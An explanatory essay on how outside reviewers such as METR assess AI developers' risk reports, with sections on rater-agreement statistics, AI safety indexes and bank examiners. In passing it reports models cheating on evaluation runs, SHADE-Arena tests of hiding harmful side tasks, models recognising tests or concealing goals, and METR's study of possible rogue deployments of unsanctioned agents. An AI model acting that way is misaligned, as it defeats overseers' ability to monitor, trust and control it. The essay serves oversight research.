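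The conversations may also have put pressure on people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in an earlier post on the same model, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure". METR treated this as a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. A bank examiner, who has a right of access to every employee, could have asked the five directly.

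METR also found problems with the survey's wording. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule a stricter tier of safeguards in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem and was more worried that staff might be wrong. Its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately, particularly the most that a new model could do with better prompts and tools. Anthropic's respondents gave estimates ranging from 30% to 700% for how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity.

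In Anthropic's favour, replacing an entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than automating all of its research, so even a 40% chance that the model can do the first would imply a smaller chance that it can do the second. Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 was still far from the higher bar. But it had not measured the distance between the two bars, and METR's point about partial automation suggests that the danger may begin between them. Mowshowitz objects to the question itself. He thinks a company has to rule the capability out to avoid stricter safeguards, so an employee's estimate of a 10% chance that the model has it should count as a reason to apply them.

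### Agreeing with the conclusion on other evidence

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original risk report. Anthropic also gave METR private evidence, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was substantially automating any dangerous field of science.

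METR's own tests were imprecise but still a reasonable basis for this conclusion. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, but even at the top of it, 66 hours, the model would fail half of the tasks that take a skilled person a week and a half. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. A model like that is very unlikely to run a whole research programme. The wide interval would be a much bigger problem for a model close to the threshold.

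The months of public use are harder to interpret, because how much they show depends on how quickly a problem would become visible. Suppose a model that could automate research had a 50% chance each month of producing a credible public report of it. Three months would pass without a report only 12.5% of the time, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that the model lacked the ability. If the monthly chance were 5%, three months would pass without a report 86% of the time, and the lack of reports would be very weak evidence. AI companies do much of the relevant research themselves and don't publish most of it, so the lower figure may be more accurate for AI R&D.

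This evidence is also unavailable when the decision to release a model is made, and it may never become available for a model that stays inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. An examiner assessing that model would have no public record to consult.

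It seems reasonable that METR considered evidence beyond what the developer submitted. It would be strange for an examiner who knew that a model was harmless to call it dangerous because its developer had written a poor report.

METR reasonably used every available source to judge whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, and it stated openly which evidence had persuaded it. Whether Anthropic's reporting would catch the next dangerous model is a separate question, which an examiner must answer mostly from the file. METR's answer to that question was unfavourable.

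METR's grades mix the quality of the developer's file with the level of risk, because the severity of an issue depends on whether METR already accepts the conclusion. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and might then have graded some issues as critical. The same flawed survey could therefore have received a worse grade in February than in May, only because three months had passed without incident. Bank examiners avoid some of this by rating components separately, so a bank with ample capital can still get a poor rating for management. METR could similarly grade the file on its contents alone before giving its view of the risk.

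### Why METR published two versions

METR sent Anthropic two reviews on 27 April. The original covered the risk report as written, and the updated one took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated review, METR dropped one significant issue, the miscounted answer, and one minor issue, the omission of the word "modest" from Anthropic's description of the software improvements in the survey question. METR then had no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence. It still objected to the reasoning, because the corrections would not make the survey more informative.

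In the post accompanying the two documents, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review because it covers the report as METR received it. This is a sensible default, since people who saw only the updated review would think the company had presented its evidence accurately and wouldn't know that an outsider had to find the error.

METR had done the same in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the 11 February version, Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, and focused on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that such goals could also come from other stages of training. METR mostly agreed with the claim but found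 "significant issues" with its rigor. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and in its second review METR rated the rigor "sufficient" and agreed with the claim.

The model had not changed in those three weeks, so the higher rating reflected a better-written argument. METR's ratings of individual claims do change with what is in the file, but its overall verdict stayed the same through the revisions in both March and May.

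### How the judgment changed over a year

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What METR assessed | Three general claims and nine routes to catastrophe | Four general claims and eight routes | Five claims |
| Main objection | The model might pursue bad goals without writing its reasoning down | The model might recognise tests of its goals, and little evidence limited its abilities | A staff survey could not show that the risk was very low |
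| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | Issues fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped 8 issues | METR dropped 2 issues |
| Verdict on the risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| Support for the verdict | The report's evidence was sufficient | METR would have been less confident without weeks of public use | The report's evidence was inadequate |

Anthropic wrote the 2025 report to practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR published one review of the final draft and mentioned the earlier issues in a footnote. Some of the 12 remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

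That first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), contains the best example of what an examiner's questions can uncover. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that it had not trained the model to keep its written reasoning looking innocent. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure of that kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report as a result. Anthropic apparently hadn't looked closely enough before METR asked, and there is no sign that it had tried to mislead anyone.

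METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR requested one-to-one interviews with staff who had not seen the official answers. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview, but one interview is weak evidence for the answers to a whole checklist.

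In March, one piece of private information changed METR's judgment in two ways. Anthropic had used a test called SHADE-Arena to measure how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a harmful side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. The second inference would be hard to capture in a scoring rule, and it is the sort of judgment people have in mind when they defend examiner discretion.

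Some of METR's outside evidence weakened Anthropic's case. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not checked the two models in the same way, but the finding still gave it a reason to doubt that Anthropic's tests would catch every kind of bad behaviour. METR remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from those tests, but it agreed with the overall rating.

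Over these three reviews the verdict hardly changed, but the support for it shifted to sources outside the developer's report. In 2025 the argument relied heavily on Opus 4's weakness, since it often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR warned then that making the same argument about later models would require harder and more realistic tests. Four months later Anthropic was relying on a survey, although METR still thought it was feasible to build tests that could set an upper limit on the abilities of models at the time.

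In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. It now also rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", according to a news item carried by the brokerage Webull (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an external review but had not done so.

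In all three reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating. The risks may really have been low each time. But until METR rejects a report's conclusion, nobody can tell from the record how bad a report would have to be for METR to do so.

### One judgment across four companies

In those reviews, Anthropic wrote the conclusion and METR decided whether to agree with it. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote the conclusion itself. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

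METR looked at the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each which confidential facts it could disclose, and wrote a single public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn quietly before agreeing to disclose its information.

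METR organised the evidence around which harmful actions agents were capable of (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether an attempt would succeed against the company's safeguards (opportunity). To judge means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's systems to working out how to imitate sunlight, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). To judge motive, it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour and more on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately.

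METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This wording is more useful than "very low" because it describes what agents could and could not do, so a later incident could prove it wrong. If a company investigated and still missed a large group of unauthorised agents from that period, METR's judgment would have been wrong. No single event could refute "very low", because unlikely things sometimes happen.

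The judgment also covers all four companies together. METR chose not to invite comparisons between them, so a reader cannot tell whether one had much weaker protections than the others. Bank examiners, by contrast, rate each bank separately and keep the rating confidential. METR's format suits a government that wants to know how worried to be about the industry, but it would not help that government decide which company to inspect first. METR designed the process to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model, and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

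## How far raters of AI risk agree

Each of METR's reviews is one organisation's judgment. Nobody appears to have tested whether a second team, given the same file on a frontier developer's risk report, would reach the same verdict. The evidence on agreement therefore comes from related tasks, such as rating chatbot answers, AI risks in general or whole companies. Raters agree well when they check whether a company disclosed a particular fact, but poorly when they judge how harmful something is.

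### Measuring agreement

Suppose two examiners each decide whether 100 model releases are acceptable.

| | Second examiner accepts | Second examiner rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examiner accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First examiner rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 releases. At these acceptance rates, chance alone would have both accept 76.6% of releases (0.88 × 0.87) and both reject 1.6% (0.12 × 0.13), which makes 78.1% agreement. Written as a formula, Cohen's kappa is

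κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. The rejections show the problem more directly. At least one examiner rejected 20 of the releases, and they agreed on only 5 of those. A developer with a doubtful model would care a great deal which examiner it got.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Two researchers independently scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They agreed on 85.2% of the items, almost the same as the imaginary examiners, but their kappa was 0.67. The companies earned 37 points out of 100 on average, so both "yes" and "no" were common and chance agreement was only about 55%. An authority whose examiners pass almost everyone should publish the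 whole table, because neither the raw percentage nor kappa is enough on its own.

In its basic form, kappa also counts a 1 against a 5 as no worse than a 4 against a 5. For graded scales, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases:

ICC = V_cases / (V_cases + V_raters + V_residual)

V_cases is the variance between cases, V_raters is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and V_residual is the remaining variance. An ICC of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance comes from differences between cases.

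The ICC depends on how much the rated cases differ. Suppose examiners' errors have a variance of 0.25, so a typical error is half a grade. If they rate a wide range of companies whose true grades have a variance of 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8. If they rate only a few leading developers whose true grades have a variance of 0.09, it falls to 0.09 / 0.34, or about 0.26, even though the examiners' errors are the same size. A low ICC among frontier developers might therefore mean only that the developers have similar true grades.

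Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that raters show (D_o) with the disagreement expected if someone pooled all their ratings and paired them at random (D_e):

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a graded scale it treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. In the example of 100 releases, D_o is 0.15 and D_e is about 0.22, so alpha is about 0.32, close to kappa. Alpha can be interpreted like kappa, and a negative value means more disagreement than random pairing would produce. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that nobody should rely on data with an alpha below 0.67.

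### Three kinds of noise

None of these statistics shows why raters disagree. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) distinguishes level noise from pattern noise. Level noise comes from differences in overall strictness. For example, one examiner might grade every developer half a point lower than a colleague does. Pattern noise comes from differences in how raters react to particular cases. An examiner with a computer security background might be harder on a company that protects its model weights badly, while a colleague is harder on one that monitors its AI agents badly. The two examiners could be equally strict on average and still rank the companies in opposite orders.

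Occasion noise is variation within one person. An examiner who rereads a risk report after some months, having forgotten the earlier rating, might change "low" to "moderate" although nothing in the file is new. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat this as the unstable part of pattern noise, so the total is

noise² = level² + stable pattern² + occasion²

The AI judge in Im's study of customer-service agents had almost no occasion noise but was still far too lenient.

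### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested whether qualified experts agree on the safety of a model's answers. They invented messages from users with problems ranging from attention disorders to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of any potential harm, its likelihood, and whether the answer was clear about the limits of AI. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each answer.

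The pooled ICC for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in the ratings reflected differences between the answers. Alpha was 0.147. The two factors closest to a risk examiner's work had lower ICCs, 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood. Scores on these two factors were also highly correlated (0.914), which suggests that the psychiatrists formed one impression of risk and used it for both scores. If AI examiners do the same, separate grades for severity and likelihood will contain less information than they appear to.

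The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers where mistakes would matter most. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points on answers that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 on answers about attention disorders. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, but the average deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and attention disorders was statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

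The low ICC probably overstates how far apart the psychiatrists were. Their average scores were between 3.64 and 4.19, so many of the answers may have been similarly good, which would lower the ICC. The strictest and most lenient psychiatrists gave the same score in a third of their comparisons.

Those two psychiatrists differed by 0.55 points on average, which is clear level noise. The gap grew to 1.69 points on the factor about AI's limits, so there was pattern noise too. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study cannot separate occasion noise from the rest.

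On the limits factor, alpha was −0.203. A difference in strictness seems to explain this more simply than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, almost regardless of how the others rated them, while the most lenient used 3, 4 and 5. Alpha's estimate of chance agreement comes from pairing ratings at random from the common pool. This sometimes matches the strict psychiatrist's 2s with each other, which counts as agreement, so real pairs of raters look worse than chance. The ICC for this factor was very low but still positive (0.087), so the three did not generally rank the answers in opposite orders.

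Averaging several raters helps when their errors are independent. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.269, three raters reach a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538, or about 0.52, which matches what the study measured. Reaching 0.8 would take about eleven raters, or about 42 for the factor on AI's limits. Having eleven psychiatrists rate each answer might be affordable for a sample of chatbot conversations, but it would be much harder to find eleven people with the expertise to judge a frontier developer and have them all read the same confidential file.

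### When experts differ on principle

More raters would not have settled the dispute about AI's limits, because the three psychiatrists were applying different standards. In interviews afterwards, the strictest said an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. The third cared most about whether the person would feel encouraged to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure.

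The strictest psychiatrist's ratings averaged 2.13 on this factor, and the most lenient psychiatrist's averaged 3.82. The midpoint, about 3, would mean that a typical answer half met the standard, which neither psychiatrist believes. A larger panel would produce a steadier average, but that average would depend on how many members thought an explicit reminder was necessary. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice made by whoever picks the panel.

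AI risk examiners can differ in the same way. Mowshowitz would apply stricter safeguards to a model with a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, but another examiner might accept 10% as low enough. They could agree on every fact about a model and still rate its developer a 4 and a 2 on the bank scale. The resulting 3 would hide their different standards.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further training would help, because experts who talk until they agree may just be conforming. They would have experts declare their approach before rating, and would treat sharp disagreement as a reason for closer human review. They may be too pessimistic about the factor that caused the most trouble. The hard part is deciding whether an explicit reminder is necessary, which more rating can't settle. Once somebody with authority decides, almost anyone can check whether an answer contains one.

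The study covered three people, all trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues present it only to show that such disagreement can happen. Psychiatrists sometimes agree better than this. In trials of the standard American diagnostic manual with real patients, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

### What 272 experts agreed on

A Delphi study is designed to remove disagreement that comes from misunderstanding. Experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 AI risks. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163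 people rated each one.

The experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts largely agreed that AI users and the wider public are the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments carry most of the responsibility.

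The experts agreed much more about extremes than about middling cases. They reached consensus on 81% of results with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). Some of this gap comes from the consensus rule. If the median is 5, about half the experts must have chosen 5, which is already close to the required 60%, whereas the median can be 3 when only a fifth chose 3. The rest of the gap would still matter to a supervisor, because difficult decisions tend to concern the middle of a scale.

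To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts on average gave a 21.5% probability to a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how widely the experts' opinions ranged. The average could be 21.5% because every expert chose roughly that number, or because a fifth of them were nearly certain of a catastrophe and the rest saw almost no danger.

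Saeri and colleagues found that the experts differed most on how probable catastrophe is. An examiner of frontier AI would have to make much the same judgment. Estimates of cybercrime risk can start from past losses, but there is no such record for misaligned AI, and the experts could not make up for that in three rounds of discussion.

Better evidence could in principle settle who is vulnerable to a risk, but who is responsible for it is mostly a question of values. People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether a cloud provider should answer for harm caused by interacting AI agents. The experts also disagreed about priorities. When they each picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular risk. Random picking would have given each risk 12.5%.

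The severity scale probably also hid some disagreement. A million deaths and the worldwide collapse of democracy both counted as catastrophic, so two experts who each answered 20% may have been imagining different events. Participants had also seen charts of the group's earlier answers, and the survey had filled in their own previous ones, so their final ratings are not 214 independent judgments. Anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to famous colleagues, but people can still move their answers towards the majority view when they can see it.

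### Grades for AI companies

Two organisations publish comparative grades of how AI companies manage safety. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent seven reviewers evidence on 37 indicators. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Reviewers gave a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

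FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the agreement statistics. This matters when companies' scores are close. Suppose reviewers' grades for a company in one domain had a standard deviation of 0.6, about two steps on the letter scale (such as from a B to a C+). The average of seven reviewers would then have a standard error of 0.23, nearly a whole step, and more if some reviewers skipped that domain. The overall scores should vary less because they combine six domains, but the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is still too small to rank them. FLI labels OpenAI's 2.28 a C in its scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

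The reviewers' comments show some of their disagreement. On governance and whistleblowing, some found too little evidence to evaluate DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that no retaliation had been reported at these companies. Whether a lack of information should count against a company is a question of principle that averaging the ratings can't answer. Because the spread of ratings is missing, changes over time are also hard to interpret. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. The companies may have changed, but the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, one of them on military use.

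SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, leaves less to each reviewer's judgment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100%. One researcher scored governance and another scored everything else. Two more checked the results, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This may well improve the scores, but it also hides how far the researchers differed at the start. SaferAI did publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see where they would have judged differently. They may want to look closely at the scores of G42, an Emirati company that came third, because SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy. According to FLI, SaferAI has since updated its online ratings,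 most recently in July 2026.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that two people scoring independently agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 items (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). If both awarded points at the final average rate of about 41%, that implies a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of roughly 0.78. The scorers were judging whether a company had disclosed something, which is much easier than judging whether its safety plans are good.

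All three indexes cover five of the same companies.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues | Order among these five in Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% | 3 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | C | 20% | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% | 5 |

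The rankings are similar, with Anthropic first and xAI last in each. SaferAI's order differs from FLI's only because Meta is one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. In the middle of SaferAI's scale, scores move in steps of 25 points, such as from 25% to 50%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, one such step on one criterion would move a company's total by about 0.4 points, so three such steps could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind.

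Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their scoring only written commitments, while FLI also considers research and behaviour. That is plausible, but FLI's grades for safety frameworks alone, which use SaferAI's own indicators, also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Both companies had revised their policies between the two assessments, so the results are not directly comparable. SaferAI's first ratings, which Time reported in October 2024, covered a wider range of evidence and also placed Google DeepMind above Meta.

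The similar rankings are not independent confirmation. SaferAI gave FLI the evidence behind its assessments for use in the frameworks domain, and all three indexes depend heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them.

### School and hospital inspectors

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether two raters independently reach the same judgment on an AI risk report, but Ofsted, the school inspectorate in England, has run such a test on school inspections. It sent two inspectors to each of 24 primary schools to decide independently whether the school was still good or needed a fuller inspection (*Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?*, 2017). They agreed on 22 schools, or 92%. With so few schools, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 98%, and how far the agreement exceeds chance depends on how many schools passed. The inspectors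 were also making a yes-or-no decision about a kind of institution they knew well.

In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd and colleagues (2017) asked hospital inspectors in England to grade ten short descriptions of hospital services on a four-point scale. Agreement varied widely between descriptions, and the inspectors' professional backgrounds explained very little of it. Simulated groups of inspectors were more reliable than individuals. The inspectors also agreed less about which category a piece of evidence belonged to, such as safety or leadership, than about how good or bad it was. AI examiners could have the same problem, because an unreported incident might count against a company's monitoring, its management or its honesty.

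### Agreement and accuracy

Poor agreement limits how accurate ratings can be. If raters' errors are random, the correlation between a rating and the truth cannot exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. The maximum is about 0.52 for one psychiatrist's rating with a reliability of 0.269, and about 0.89 for a panel's rating with a reliability of 0.8.

High agreement between raters does not show that their judgments are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 releases are dangerous, and two examiners both reject the same 5 harmless ones and accept all the others. Their kappa is 1, which means perfect agreement, but they have missed every dangerous release. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Training clinicians to agree with each other would not by itself make those predictions more accurate.

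Raters who rely on the same evidence will repeat its errors. FLI has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and SaferAI takes written commitments at face value, though it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. METR found the miscounted staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report only by asking Anthropic questions, so graders who read only the report could all have accepted the wrong count.

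Members of a panel can also share an outlook. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. In the forecasting tournaments they cite, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, compared with more than 10% for most of the risks in the Delphi study. The tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, for example 800 million deaths instead of one million, which explains an unknown part of the gap. Closer agreement within either group would not show which group was better calibrated.

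## What bank ratings show about examiner discretion

Researchers can compare bank ratings with what later happened to the banks, because US regulators keep tens of thousands of confidential ratings and hundreds of US banks failed in the years after 2008. Studies of these records show that a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, but also that examiners notice trouble before it appears in the bank's figures. Examiners of AI developers may be just as perceptive, but they will probably produce ratings so slowly that it could take a century to collect enough to tell.

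### The same bank under two agencies

A strict regulator is hard to tell from one that supervises bad banks, because US banks partly choose their regulator. A bank can take its charter from a state or the federal government, and a bank that plans risky lending may prefer the agency it expects to be more lenient.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) got around this problem using a 1994 law intended to reduce paperwork. Before the law, a state-chartered bank could face a state and a federal examination in the same year. Under the new arrangement, state and federal examiners take turns on a fixed schedule at banks in good condition. The federal examiner comes from the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and from the FDIC otherwise.

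The schedule determines whether state or federal examiners come next, regardless of the bank's condition. A bank's weak years may coincide with federal visits by chance, but across thousands of banks these coincidences should cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues compared each bank's ratings from state examiners with its ratings from federal examiners between 1996 and 2010. They could therefore attribute a consistent difference to the examiners.

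| Federal agency taking turns with the states | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| Both together | 62% | 45% |

If state and federal examiners applied the same standard, each would make about half of the downgrades. In the whole sample, federal examiners made 62% and state examiners 38%, a ratio of 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues write that federal examiners downgrade banks almost twice as often as state examiners, which is slightly too high for the whole sample and too low for the Federal Reserve, where the ratio is 2.7. For downgrades to 3 or worse, which matter most to a bank, the ratio is 2.2. The gap appeared in all six rating components and was widest for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgment.

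Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence that the states were too lenient, which the difference in strictness alone does not show. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and their banks had more difficulty repaying bailout money from the 2008 crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's past gap raised its likelihood of becoming a "problem bank" by 40%.

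The problem-bank result is weaker than it sounds because it uses old ratings to predict new ones. Regulators define a problem bank as one with a composite rating of 4 or 5. Bank failures are a more independent check, but the comparison is between whole states, and a weak local economy could cause both failures and leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they examined.

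### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' association, had already criticized an earlier draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) in a letter to the economists. The association acknowledged that it could not challenge the calculations because it lacked access to the ratings, so it challenged the assumptions (CSBS, 2012).

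Its main objection was that state and federal examinations are not independent. The agencies share findings, often join each other's visits and discuss downgrades before issuing them. In a joint examination both agencies decide the rating, but the study credits it to the agency that managed the visit. The overlap is probably real, but it doesn't explain the gap. Crediting shared decisions to one agency would normally make state and federal ratings look more alike, so the real difference may be larger than the study found. Agarwal and colleagues also got similar results when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations are standard.

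CSBS also pointed out that regulators can change a rating between visits. They often did so during the financial crisis, when they lacked the staff to visit every bank whose quarterly figures were deteriorating. This is a fair correction, and these interim downgrades could distort the comparison if one side issued more of them than the other, but CSBS gave no figures.

CSBS is most convincing when it argues in its letter that the harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one. A state examiner may know that a local downturn is temporary, or that a bank's managers are already fixing a problem. CSBS also gives an example of federal leniency. In November 2008, Citigroup's national banks were so short of cash that their federal supervisor was close to shutting them, yet it rated Citigroup's liquidity a 3. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, asked how this was possible. The head of the supervising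 agency answered that the 3 reflected Citigroup's expected condition after a rescue that the FDIC's board was about to consider. Bair replied that the FDIC did not rate liquidity that way. The two agencies had the same facts but disagreed about whether a rating should describe a bank before or after its rescue.

The 2012 draft had suggested that banks had captured some state regulators, a claim CSBS called insulting and unsubstantiated. The 2013 version replaced that explanation with state regulators' concern for local economies and their shortage of money and staff. CSBS's letter gave good reasons to doubt that the stricter group of examiners was always right, but it did not undermine the finding that two groups of trained examiners, using the same scale on the same banks, differed consistently.

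### Measuring one examiner's judgment

The agency an examiner works for explains only a small part of the disagreement. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Federal examiners were on average 0.07 points tougher than state examiners. Within each group, individual examiners' averages had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, more than twice the gap between federal and state examiners.

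To measure discretion, Agarwal and colleagues first predicted each rating from figures the bank had already reported, such as its capital, profits, loan growth and overdue loans. They also adjusted for the state and the quarter. Discretion is the part of the rating that the prediction does not explain:

D = R − R̂

D is the rating the examiner gave (R) minus the rating predicted from the bank's figures (R̂). If the predicted rating is 2.2 and the examiner gives a 3, D is +0.8.

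The 0.8 residual could mean that the examiner found something alarming in the loan files, is strict with every bank, or reacted to this bank in a way that a colleague would not. The prediction could also be poor. One examination is not enough to tell which explanation is right. But examiners rotate among the banks in a region, so over many examinations each examiner should find about the same mixture of good and bad surprises. An examiner whose residuals average +0.3 over many banks is therefore probably strict.

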